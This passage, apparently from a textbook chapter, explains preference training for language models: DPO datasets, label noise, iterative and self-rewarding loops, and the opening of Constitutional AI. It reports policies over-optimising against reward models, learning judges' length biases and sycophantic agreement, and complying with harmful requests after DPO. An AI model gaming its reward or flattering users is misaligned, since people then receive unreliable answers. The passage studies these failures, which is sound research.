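An offline dataset is complete before training starts, so engineers can inspect it, filter it and reuse it for several models. However, it contains no labels for new behaviours the policy develops during training.

### From prompts to preference pairs

The usual recipe took shape in 2023, when Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts. They collected four responses to each prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4 score them. In his textbook chapter *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert calls it the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the wide use of DPO.

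Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Hugging Face, is the best-known early example of training on these scores. Tunstall and colleagues took the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen response and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. They then used DPO to train a model on these pairs. The model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. A public version of the paired dataset has 61,135 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025, *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*).

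The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) scaled up this recipe for its open models. Its Tülu 3 dataset starts from 271,000 prompts and uses GPT-4o as the judge, at a cost of about $10,000 according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The dataset for OLMo 2 has 378,341 pairs. According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the responses came from 20 models, and the rejected response was again chosen at random from those that scored below the top.

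When Ai2 updated the recipe for its next generation of models, a newer judge (GPT-4.1) and newer response models gave no gain over the OLMo 2 data, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025). This was probably because nearly all the response models had become good, so the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. To widen the gap, Ai2 always included responses from weaker models and used the worst, rather than a random one, as the rejected response. It also built a second set of pairs without a judge. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's response was better.

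The table gives the average over nine benchmarks after DPO on each kind of data, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter development model.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the model after SFT) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge, newer response models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
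| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs together | 60.4 |

Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary conversation, uses both kinds of pairs plus 10,000 multi-turn conversations, for a total of about 260,000 prompts. Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, uses 200,000 prompts and only unjudged pairs, because there were too few open reasoning models for a varied pool.

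Ai2 then removed prompts that overlapped with its benchmarks, and chosen responses in which a model claimed to be another company's product. It did not filter the rejected responses, reasoning that a flawed one may still provide a useful contrast. For chat prompts, it also dropped pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Without this limit, about a fifth of pairs had a chosen response over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one, whether the label came from GPT-4.1 or was based on model size.

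The policy then makes one pass through the data. Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic-puzzle benchmark peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising at that point. Ai2 therefore tried several dataset sizes and learning rates and kept the model that did best on its own tests. Reinforcement learning is the third stage. For Olmo 3.1 Think, the successor to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ai2 extended this stage and left the DPO stage unchanged. In Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, DPO instead comes after reinforcement learning, according to *Represented but misread* (2026).

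### One DPO step with a right label and a wrong one

Suppose that training with $\beta=0.1$ has made some progress on a pair of responses. The log-ratio, $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, is $+2$ for the chosen response and $-3$ for the rejected one. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. These shifts are small per token, because the log-ratio is summed over the whole response. For a response of 200 tokens, $+2$ is an average of 0.01 per token.

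Multiplying by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is $m=0.5$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$, and the weight on the update is $\sigma(-0.5)=0.378$.

Now suppose the judge labelled this pair the wrong way round. The margin becomes −0.5, the loss rises to 0.974 and the weight is $\sigma(0.5)=0.622$. The policy had the right order, and the wrong label produces a gradient in the opposite direction that is 1.65 times as large as the right label's would have been. This ratio is $e^m$, where $m$ is the margin under the correct label, so at a margin of 3 the gradient from a wrong label is about 20 times as large. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy seems to get wrong, and once the policy is good, many of those are pairs that the judge got wrong.

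Over many similar pairs the right labels can still win by number. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the average push towards the correct order is

$$(1-e)\,\sigma(-m) - e\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m)-e.$$

In the example, the push is $0.378-e$, where $e$ is the fraction of wrong labels. It falls to 0.158 when 22% of the labels are wrong and disappears at about 38%. The margin $m$ stops growing when $\sigma(m)=1-e$, and random flips shrink the margin in a reward model in the same way.

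This average depends on the policy treating similar pairs alike. But a large model can memorise individual pairs, especially over several passes through the data, and then the correct labels on similar pairs don't cancel out a wrong one.

### Allowing for wrong labels

One remedy is to build an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$ into the loss. Conservative DPO treats every label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

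$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts the expected effect of the flips instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The two formulas look alike but behave quite differently. The table applies them to the worked example, with a true flip rate of 22% and $\varepsilon$ set to match.

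| Loss | Push from a right label | Push from a wrong label | Average push towards the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.158 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.158 | 0.402 | 0.034 |
| Robust DPO | 0.770 | 1.015 | 0.378 |

Conservative DPO weakens every label, and its average gradient is small here because the policy is already close to the point where that loss is minimised. It limits memorisation because each label stops raising the margin at $\log(0.78/0.22)=1.27$, whereas plain DPO keeps raising it at any margin. Robust DPO restores the average gradient that clean labels would give. However, its individual gradients are larger, including those from wrong labels, so its updates are noisier and it needs more data to average out the noise.

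Soft labels replace the single flip rate with the judge's probability $q$ for each pair, so the push becomes $q-\sigma(m)$. If the judge had given the chosen response only 60%, the push in the example would be −0.022, because the policy already separates the two responses by more than a 60% label justifies. None of these losses helps against a systematic bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, because a flip rate treats every error as random.

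Selecting pairs avoids some of the problem, since a judge is less likely to confuse a very good response with a very bad one. Ai2's two changes to its judged pairs raised the average from 55.4 to 57.4 without changing the loss. Some of that gain may come from more instructive contrasts rather than fewer wrong labels, and the experiment can't separate the two. The 100-token limit filters against one specific bias. It lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks after DPO. However, the staff who read the outputs nearly always preferred the shorter answers, and the model did better after the later reinforcement learning.

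Two experiments suggest that moderate label noise may do less harm than the worked step implies. Geng and colleagues paired responses from a larger and a smaller model, labelled the larger model's response as better, and then had GPT-4o label the same pairs. The labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs. Training on either set gave about the same average over eleven benchmarks, 63.4 with the size rule and 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels, although scores on single benchmarks differed. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained separately on each combination of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Training it to prefer right solutions to wrong ones gave 57.3%, and the reverse gave 56.6%. All the solutions came from the same smaller model, so the pairs may have taught the policy something about reasoning or style that has little to do with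 the final answer.

### What a fixed dataset cannot correct

Noise-tolerant losses and filters reduce the effect of errors in the existing labels. Other problems arise because the dataset has no labels for the policy's current outputs.

The most direct problem is coverage. If Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, the policy may rarely write anything like either. If the policy often makes a mistake that neither Qwen model makes, the dataset contains no example of it. DPO can then change how often the policy makes that mistake only as a side effect of changing shared weights.

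It is uncertain how much training on another model's responses hurts performance. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, swapped the preference data of two models. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons with an older GPT-3 model after training on pairs that included its own responses, and 68.5% after training on pairs that included responses from Llama 7B. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so both differences could be due to chance. Which model was trained mattered far more than whose responses it learned from. But both models were small and had learned from the same teacher, which probably made their responses more alike.

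New errors can also appear during training, and a dataset labelled beforehand can't penalise them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traces several unwanted behaviours to OLMo 2's DPO stage. Some are easy to see, such as longer answers and heavier formatting. More seriously, the model began to comply with harmful requests when the prompt also contained a distracting element. Testing a fix for this meant changing the dataset and rerunning the whole DPO stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training on neutral pairs can pass on sycophantic agreement, which is agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Checking such pairs for sycophantic answers may therefore not reveal the problem.

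Training can also make the chosen response less likely. In the worked step, the log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave a margin of 0.5. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same margin, loss and gradient weight, but the policy is then only 14% as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response. The lost probability has moved to responses that the dataset doesn't label. Geng and colleagues saw the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on responses from Qwen 2.5 72B paired with responses from the 32B or 14B version. These were the only two of their 21 model pairings that left the policy worse than before training. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses were much better than the policy's own, so lowering the probability of the rejected one taught the policy to avoid good behaviour. Najafi and Fyshe propose a loss with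 an added term that raises the probability of both responses, and raises the chosen one more. In their tests, it preserved general language ability better than DPO did.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, no loss of the DPO type can improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is weak without making it worse on prompts where the reference model was already as good as it could be. This is because the loss depends on how the policy differs from the reference model, and on almost any data some change from that model lowers the loss. Suppose 73% of people prefer the first of two possible answers, and the reference model already gives it 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's minimum is at odds of about 60,000 to 1 for the first answer. This counts as damage if the policy should reflect the spread of people's preferences,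 as Hu and colleagues assume in their main illustration, but not if it should always give the more popular answer.

### The imitation objection

In many offline datasets, the judge is a stronger model than the policy, and strong models also write the chosen responses. The policy might therefore improve simply by copying better text, with the comparisons contributing very little. Sharma and colleagues made the best-known case for this view.

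Sharma and colleagues noticed that popular pipelines used two different teachers. GPT-3.5, a relatively weak model, wrote the responses for SFT, while GPT-4 supplied the labels for the preference stage. The preference stage then looked very effective, with gains of more than 10 percentage points in win rate for most models. They tested having GPT-4 write the SFT responses too, using the same set of prompts for every group of models. One group went through SFT on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts. Another went through SFT on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, followed by DPO with GPT-4's labels on the remaining 90%.

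SFT alone on GPT-4's responses matched or beat the two-stage pipeline of SFT followed by DPO for every model tested. DPO added little or nothing when GPT-4 was both the SFT teacher and the judge. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

GPT-4 judged the final models with the same prompt it had used to label the training pairs, which should have favoured DPO and makes the result more striking. However, the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that GPT-4 gave higher scores to models that had copied it directly because their text resembled its own.

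Sharma and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a toy problem that has 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. One copy of the student learns to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's responses. Another learns from preference labels, all correct, on 500,000 pairs of the student's own responses. The imitator gets the higher average reward. Preference training reweights what the student already writes, and this student almost never writes anything as good as the teacher's typical response. A lower $\beta$ would in theory let it move further from its starting point, but it would then depend on reward estimates for responses it had hardly ever sampled. By the same argument, preference training could do better than imitation if the student sometimes wrote responses better than the teacher's usual ones. Sharma and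 colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to replacing people with AI models in the standard RLHF pipeline.

Geng and colleagues tested the objection by removing the stronger teacher. They filtered UltraFeedback until every response came from a model weaker than the one in training. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected from copying worse text. DPO on the same responses, each paired with an even weaker alternative, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5. In another test, the same model learned to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its score rose to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gains are small, but imitation can't explain them because the training data contained no responses from a stronger model.

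The gains were larger in a realistic setting. Geng and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3, which scored 57.2, to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, which has a similar score, over responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. This raised its score to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for training on the original Tülu 3 data, which used much stronger response models and a GPT-4o judge. The starting model had already learned from strong responses, including some by GPT-4o, so on Sharma and colleagues' account it should have gained little. Across the 21 Qwen pairings, scores rose with the quality gap between the two responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off.

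A simple geometric model shows how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. It represents the student and each teacher as a direction in space, and measures skill by the cosine of the angle to the ideal direction. Suppose the student's cosine is 0.8, the better teacher's is 0.5 and the worse teacher's is 0.3. Imitating either teacher would turn the student away from the ideal direction, but the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's has a component of $0.5-0.3=0.2$ along it. This difference also contains the teachers' own errors, but in a space with many dimensions these are nearly always at right angles to the student's errors and do little harm at first. Geng and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression (a basic two-class classification method), such a student improves with high probability if training stops at the right time. Language models don't satisfy the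 assumptions of the proof, but the need to stop at the right time fits the finding that too much preference data can hurt.

The Olmo 3 results show the same contrast with a much stronger teacher. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made Olmo 3 Think worse, but the model still improved when it was trained with DPO to prefer that reasoning to Qwen3 0.6B's. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think rose from 66.2% to 70.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8% to 81.9% on a coding benchmark, though it lost about three points on following precise instructions.

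These replies rebut the charge of imitation more convincingly than they support the use of an AI judge. Geng and colleagues used no judge for their pairs, and Ai2 used none for half of its recipe. Both assumed instead that a larger model writes better responses. The clearest evidence that judging adds something is that the average score rose from 57.6 to 60.4 when Ai2 combined judged pairs with unjudged ones. Over two thirds of that rise comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

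Relying on model size has its own risk, because the policy can learn any consistent difference between the two models' responses. Geng and colleagues showed this with a harmless feature, the number of bold section headings. Their Llama 3.2 3B model normally wrote about six per response, but after DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines a possible safeguard, drawing the chosen and rejected responses for each prompt from several different models. That makes one model's habits a less reliable cue, but it would not remove a habit that all the stronger models share.

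## Closed-loop retraining on the policy's own outputs

Unlike a fixed dataset, closed-loop training supplies labels for the responses the policy currently writes. However, each round can also train the judge's errors into the policy's weights. If the policy is its own judge, training can make those errors worse.

### One round, and what changes before the next

Xu and colleagues introduced the basic procedure in 2023 under the name iterative DPO, with a fixed reward model as the judge. In each round, a frozen copy of the current policy samples several responses to each prompt, and the judge scores them. The highest-scoring response is paired with the lowest-scoring one, as chosen and rejected respectively. If all the responses to a prompt tie, it is left out of that round's pairs. The policy then trains on the pairs with DPO, and the updated policy generates the responses for the next round.

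Sampling more responses helps mainly because the best of them is likely to be better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected one worse adds little once the two clearly differ.

Trainers usually use new prompts in each round so that the policy doesn't memorise old pairs. *POET* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite prompts for image generators, used 10,000 of its roughly 60,000 prompts in each round. The average win rate rose for six rounds, by which time the model had seen every prompt once. After that, image quality and aesthetics declined, although the images continued to match their prompts better. The timing suggests overfitting on reused prompts, but further optimisation might have caused the same decline with new ones.

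The learning-rate schedule also restarts each round, because it ends at a value so small that later rounds would have little effect. Optimisers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, which come from the previous round's pairs, and this is a reason to clear them.

The most consequential change is to the reference model, which is usually the policy from the end of the previous round. Suppose the reward $r$ stays the same and every round reaches its optimum. The first round ends at $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\pi_1$ as the new reference model, the second ends at $\pi_2\propto\pi_0\exp(2r/\beta)$, and after $T$ rounds

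$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{T}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

This is the policy that a single round would reach with $\beta$ divided by $T$. With two equally likely responses, rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, the better response has a 73% probability after one round and 99.3% after five. The KL penalty therefore limits each step but not the total distance from the original model. If the trainer kept the original reference model, every round with the same judge would have the same optimum, and further rounds would only add labels on newer responses.

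### A fixed outside judge

By the same formula, if a fixed judge's bias adds $b$ to the reward of any response with a certain feature, the log-odds in favour of that feature rise by $b/\beta$ in each round. The policy therefore becomes more and more biased, even though the judge's bias stays the same.

A good outside judge can still improve a model a great deal. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) trained two models of about 7 billion parameters for two rounds, using an external reward model supplemented with correct answers from the training tasks. Llama-2's average on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.4 to 58.9 in the first round and 59.4 in the second. Llama-3's rose from 80.2 to 83.1, then fell to 82.1. Most judges don't have access to correct answers, so these gains are probably close to the best case.

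In *BideDPO* (2025), a vision-language model scored generated images. Results improved for three rounds and dropped slightly in the fourth. The researchers suspect that the generator had begun to fit the scorer's biases and that its preferred and rejected images had become too similar to be informative. They did not test either explanation separately.

### A reward model retrained in each round

A reward model trained on the latest responses matches the policy's current outputs better than one trained before the first round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how much this helps over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human annotators and labelled the policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. A much smaller reward model (70 million parameters in the main runs) learned from these labels, and PPO then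 trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it. The large model's scores, called gold scores, showed whether the policy had really improved.

In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. In later rounds, they stayed positive at that divergence. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small gap between the two reward models' scores remained after four.

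Wolf and colleagues got higher gold scores by retraining on the labels from all rounds together than by using only the newest labels or a sample of the same size from every round. Restarting the policy from its SFT version in each round was the most reliable choice, although it discards what the policy has learned. When they continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised early and didn't recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

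In RLAIF, an AI judge takes the place of the large reward model, so the experiment suggests that retraining can make a reward model agree more closely with its judge. Retraining can't correct differences between the judge's preferences and people's, so if the judge favours long answers, every new reward model will learn to favour them too.

### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy to judge its own outputs. Because the policy judges by following a prompt, it might become a better judge as it gets better at following instructions, whereas a frozen reward model can't improve during training.

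Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. They used about 3,200 examples to train the model to answer and another 1,630 to train it to judge. Each judging example had a response, a short justification and a score out of five. People had ranked the responses but had not written justifications, so an earlier fine-tuned model wrote them, and the researchers kept those whose scores agreed with the human ranking. They called the resulting model M1.

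A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts, and M1 sampled four responses to each. M1 scored every response three times with a rubric that adds one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the average score became the reward. Pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt gave 3,964 pairs, and training M1 on them with DPO produced M2. M2 went through the same steps and produced 6,942 pairs for training M3.

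| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10, graded by GPT-4 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Average response length, relative to M1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

In a blind comparison of responses to 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also favoured the later models. The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

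The win rates are hard to interpret because the answers grew longer, and GPT-4 may have favored longer answers. The loop also wasn't entirely closed, because Claude 2's comparisons of saved versions of the policy during training determined when to stop.

The evidence that the policy became a better judge is weaker still. The judging examples raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% before any self-training. Two rounds of self-training then added only three points on a test set of 541 examples, so part of that increase may be chance. The main comparison also has no run with M1 frozen as the judge, so M3 might have done equally well with M1's labels. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary and expect the improvement to level off in practice.

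### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, adds training that directly targets judging. The same model, initially Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers prompts, judges its answers and compares its own judgements. It writes seven responses to each prompt and judges each response eleven times. For the response whose scores vary most, the model compares judgements in pairs and decides which follows the rubric better. It sees each pair in both orders. These comparisons give each judgement an Elo rating, and the highest- and lowest-rated judgements form a preference pair. DPO then trains the model on pairs of judgements and pairs of responses.

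To keep responses from growing longer, as they had in self-rewarding training, Wu and colleagues used the shortest response with a score near the top as the preferred one and the longest with a score near the bottom as the rejected one. They applied the same rule to a self-rewarding baseline. Over four rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, statistically corrected for length, rose from 25.5% to 39.4% with meta-rewarding and from 25.5% to 35.5% with the baseline.

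The case for training the judge is weaker than these final figures suggest. After three rounds, the two methods were almost level, at 35.5% and 34.9%. Most of the lead appeared in the fourth round, when Wu and colleagues had stopped training the judge. The fourth-round runs also used different settings for the length rule, although a stricter setting raised the baseline only to 35.8%.

They trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and by then the model had become biased. When comparing two judgements with different scores, it initially chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. When the scores were equal, the share of cases in which it chose whichever judgement came first rose from 48% to 88%. As a result of the bias towards higher scores, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left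 little room to distinguish good responses from better ones.

### How a self-judge's errors compound

A fixed judge repeats its bias, but a self-judge can also strengthen it. As a toy model with invented numbers, let $b_t$ be the judge's bias in round $t$, and suppose that training on biased labels multiplies it by $g$:

$$b_{t+1}=g\,b_t .$$

If the bias grows by 20% per round, then $g=1.2$ and the bias is about 2.5 times as large after five rounds. The bias the policy accumulates over those rounds totals $7.4\,b_0/\beta$, compared with $5\,b_0/\beta$ for a fixed judge. Over so few rounds, most of the total comes from repeating the original bias. If training instead shrank the bias by 20% per round, the total would be $3.4\,b_0/\beta$, and self-judging would be safer than a fixed judge with the same initial bias.

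Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a form of self-rewarding for which the recurrence holds exactly. The reward is the policy's own log-probability for the response, $r_t=\log\pi_t$. Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta},$$

so the log-odds between any two responses grow by a factor of $1+1/\beta$ in every round. With $\beta=5$, the factor is 1.2. A policy that gives a wrong answer a probability of 60% and the right answer 40% would then give the wrong answer 73% after five rounds.

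Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model, meaning one that spreads its probability thinly over many responses, fades exponentially with the number of rounds. Training fails if the policy gives its most likely response a probability of one half or less. The result therefore guarantees that the policy will become confident in its answers. The policy would also become correct if its most likely answers were right to begin with.

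*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model online to answer 64 ten-option questions with a single letter, rewarding it for agreeing with itself. The model usually collapsed, giving the same letter for most questions. With a bonus for varied answers, every run collapsed at the smaller bonus tested and none did at the larger one. The experiment shows that such a loop can collapse, but it gives little indication of how often full self-rewarding does, because the model is small and the reward is much cruder than a prompted judge.

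### Why later rounds help less

Even an unbiased judge would have more trouble telling responses apart in later rounds. As the policy improves, even its worst response to a prompt tends to be good. Training also makes its responses less varied, which brings the best and worst closer together. A scoring scale with a fixed maximum makes this harder still, because it leaves little room to separate good responses.

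Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds of self-rewarding, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size. A smaller gap makes the labels less reliable. Suppose a judge scores each response with an independent random error whose standard deviation is one point. The judge would order a pair correctly 92% of the time if the true gap were two points, but only 56% of the time if the gap were a ninth of that.

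The policy also learns less from a correct label. One factor in the DPO gradient is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove, under a smoothness assumption, that this difference approaches zero as the model's internal representations of the two responses converge.

A vanishing gradient would make training stall but wouldn't make the policy worse, so a decline must have another cause, such as wrong labels or overfitting. Both stalls and declines occur. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model to restructure mathematical proofs, for example by making them shorter or more modular. Most of its gains came within two or three rounds, after which performance levelled off or declined. The researchers interpret this as running out of useful changes to learn, not as instability. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary iterative DPO had a length-corrected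 win rate against GPT-4.1-nano of 28.7% after two rounds and 23.4% after three.

One measure of quality can improve over repeated training rounds while another gets worse. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to describe another model's internal activity in words, with up to six rounds of DPO. The descriptions recovered more of the original content in each of the early rounds, and the gains were smaller later, but repetition within each description kept increasing. The researchers therefore used validation results to choose a round instead of automatically keeping the last one.

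In these studies, retraining stayed useful for about two to six rounds, but the tasks were very different and nobody has established a general limit. Most of the language models were also small by current standards.

### Old checkpoints as anchors

Wang, Wang and colleagues widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses by also drawing rejected responses from the model as it was before the first round. The current policy and this old checkpoint each generate seven responses to every prompt, and the current policy scores all of them. The chosen response is the current policy's best, and the rejected one is the lowest-scoring from either model. After four rounds, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 25.7%, compared with 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding.

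The full method also looks for better chosen responses. It trains a temporary model on the pairs described above and uses it to answer the same prompts. If one of these responses outscores the current best, it becomes the chosen response, and the current policy trains on the revised pairs. Two rounds, which involve as many training runs as four ordinary rounds, reached 27.9%. The advantage was smaller for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 38.7% against 35.6%.

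Most of the improvement came from changing the rejected responses, which seems to conflict with the argument that their quality matters little. Both can be true, because the argument depends on a clear difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and later rounds may lack one.

Pairing new responses with old ones carries the same risk as pairing a larger model's responses with a smaller model's, because the policy can learn any habit that separates the two. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested this pairing without a judge. The researchers first trained a trait into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each later cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen responses and the original model wrote the rejected ones. One of the traits tested persisted or grew in most configurations, and in some runs it ended at an extreme. Repeated fine-tuning changed little in most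 of the paper's experiments, so this growth probably depends on the setup.

*TPMM-DPO* also uses old checkpoints, merging their weights to build the reference model for each new round. After the third round, the win rate of ordinary iterative DPO had fallen to 23.4%, compared with 31.6% for merging with a simple average and 38.8% for merging with a learned weighting of the checkpoints. This fits the earlier calculation, because a reference model that includes older policies should slow the drift from the starting point.

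### Agreement between successive models

CREAM, the method of Wang, He and colleagues, uses disagreement between successive versions of the policy as a sign of unreliable labels. Their 7-billion-parameter models judged poorly when prompted for scores, so the method ranks responses by DPO's implicit reward, with the initial model as the reference model. The current policy and its predecessor both rank five responses to each prompt. Let $C$ be the average fraction of pairs that they put in the same order. The loss is

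$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+\succ y^-)+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^-\succ y^+),$$

where $y^+$ is the current policy's top-ranked response and $y^-$ its lowest-ranked. This is conservative DPO with an assumed flip rate of $1-C$, except that the flip rate now comes from the models' disagreement. If they agree on 92% of pairs, the loss stops raising the margin at about 2.4.

The table gives Llama-3's average score on the five benchmarks. The self-rewarding baseline also uses the implicit reward, so it isn't a direct test of the prompted judging in Yuan and colleagues' method.

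| Preference rounds completed | Self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 |
| 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 |
| 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 |
| 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 |
| 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 |

CREAM also stopped improving after three rounds, but it prevented the collapse. Slower training explains only a small part of this. When Wang, He and colleagues reduced the weight of the DPO loss to a quarter, the baseline reached 81.32 after two rounds.

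But two successive models can agree on a wrong ranking, and CREAM then treats the error as reliable. Its rankings were correct on no more than about 70% of test pairs. Llama-2, the weaker model, rose only from 49.4 to 50.5 in two rounds of CREAM, nine points less than with the outside reward model and correct answers. The paper also gives what seems to be the same early agreement rate as 0.73 in one table and 0.39 in another. This unresolved discrepancy matters because when the rate is below one half, the loss trains the policy towards the reverse of its own ranking.

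### Outside judges and human labels

Replacing the self-judge with an outside one helps if the new judge is better. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried two sizes of Auto-J, a model built for judging. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judging by Llama 3.1 8B, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. But a larger judge can also do worse. Wu and colleagues replaced their self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, and got a first-round win rate of 24.6% instead of 27.9%. They suspect the reward model favoured long responses.

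In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, training on 1,630 judging examples filtered by human rankings improved the judge far more than two rounds of self-training did. But all of those examples came before the first round, so the experiment doesn't show whether new human labels could correct a bias that appears later.

SPIN, a method from Chen and colleagues, is the closest test of a human anchor in every round. It always uses a dataset's answer as the chosen response and the policy's own as the rejected one. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' comparison, SPIN's length-corrected win rate after four rounds was 8.9%, barely above the 8.7% before training and far below self-rewarding's 19.9%. They describe the chosen answers as human data, but most of their prompts came from UltraFeedback, where language models wrote the answers. The result shows the limits of fixed answers that the policy may soon match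 or surpass. It doesn't test the more promising option of having people relabel a small sample of the policy's latest pairs in each round.

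## Online reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on AI labels

In closed-loop training, a judge labels a new batch of responses before each round. A reward model removes the need to pause for labeling because it can score each response as soon as the policy generates it. But the reward model is trained on an earlier model's responses, so its scores can become less accurate as the policy changes.

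In the standard two-stage form of RLAIF, engineers first train a reward model on the judge's labels, then freeze it and use it to score the policy's fresh responses during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues point out that even a very large judge may be affordable, because it produces all its labels before reinforcement learning begins.

### Constitutional AI from start to finish

Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, instead of giving evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". They began with a model trained only for helpfulness, using human labels, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to criticise its answer according to a principle from the constitution and to rewrite it. The criticism mentioned invasion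 of privacy, and the new answer advised against the hacking.

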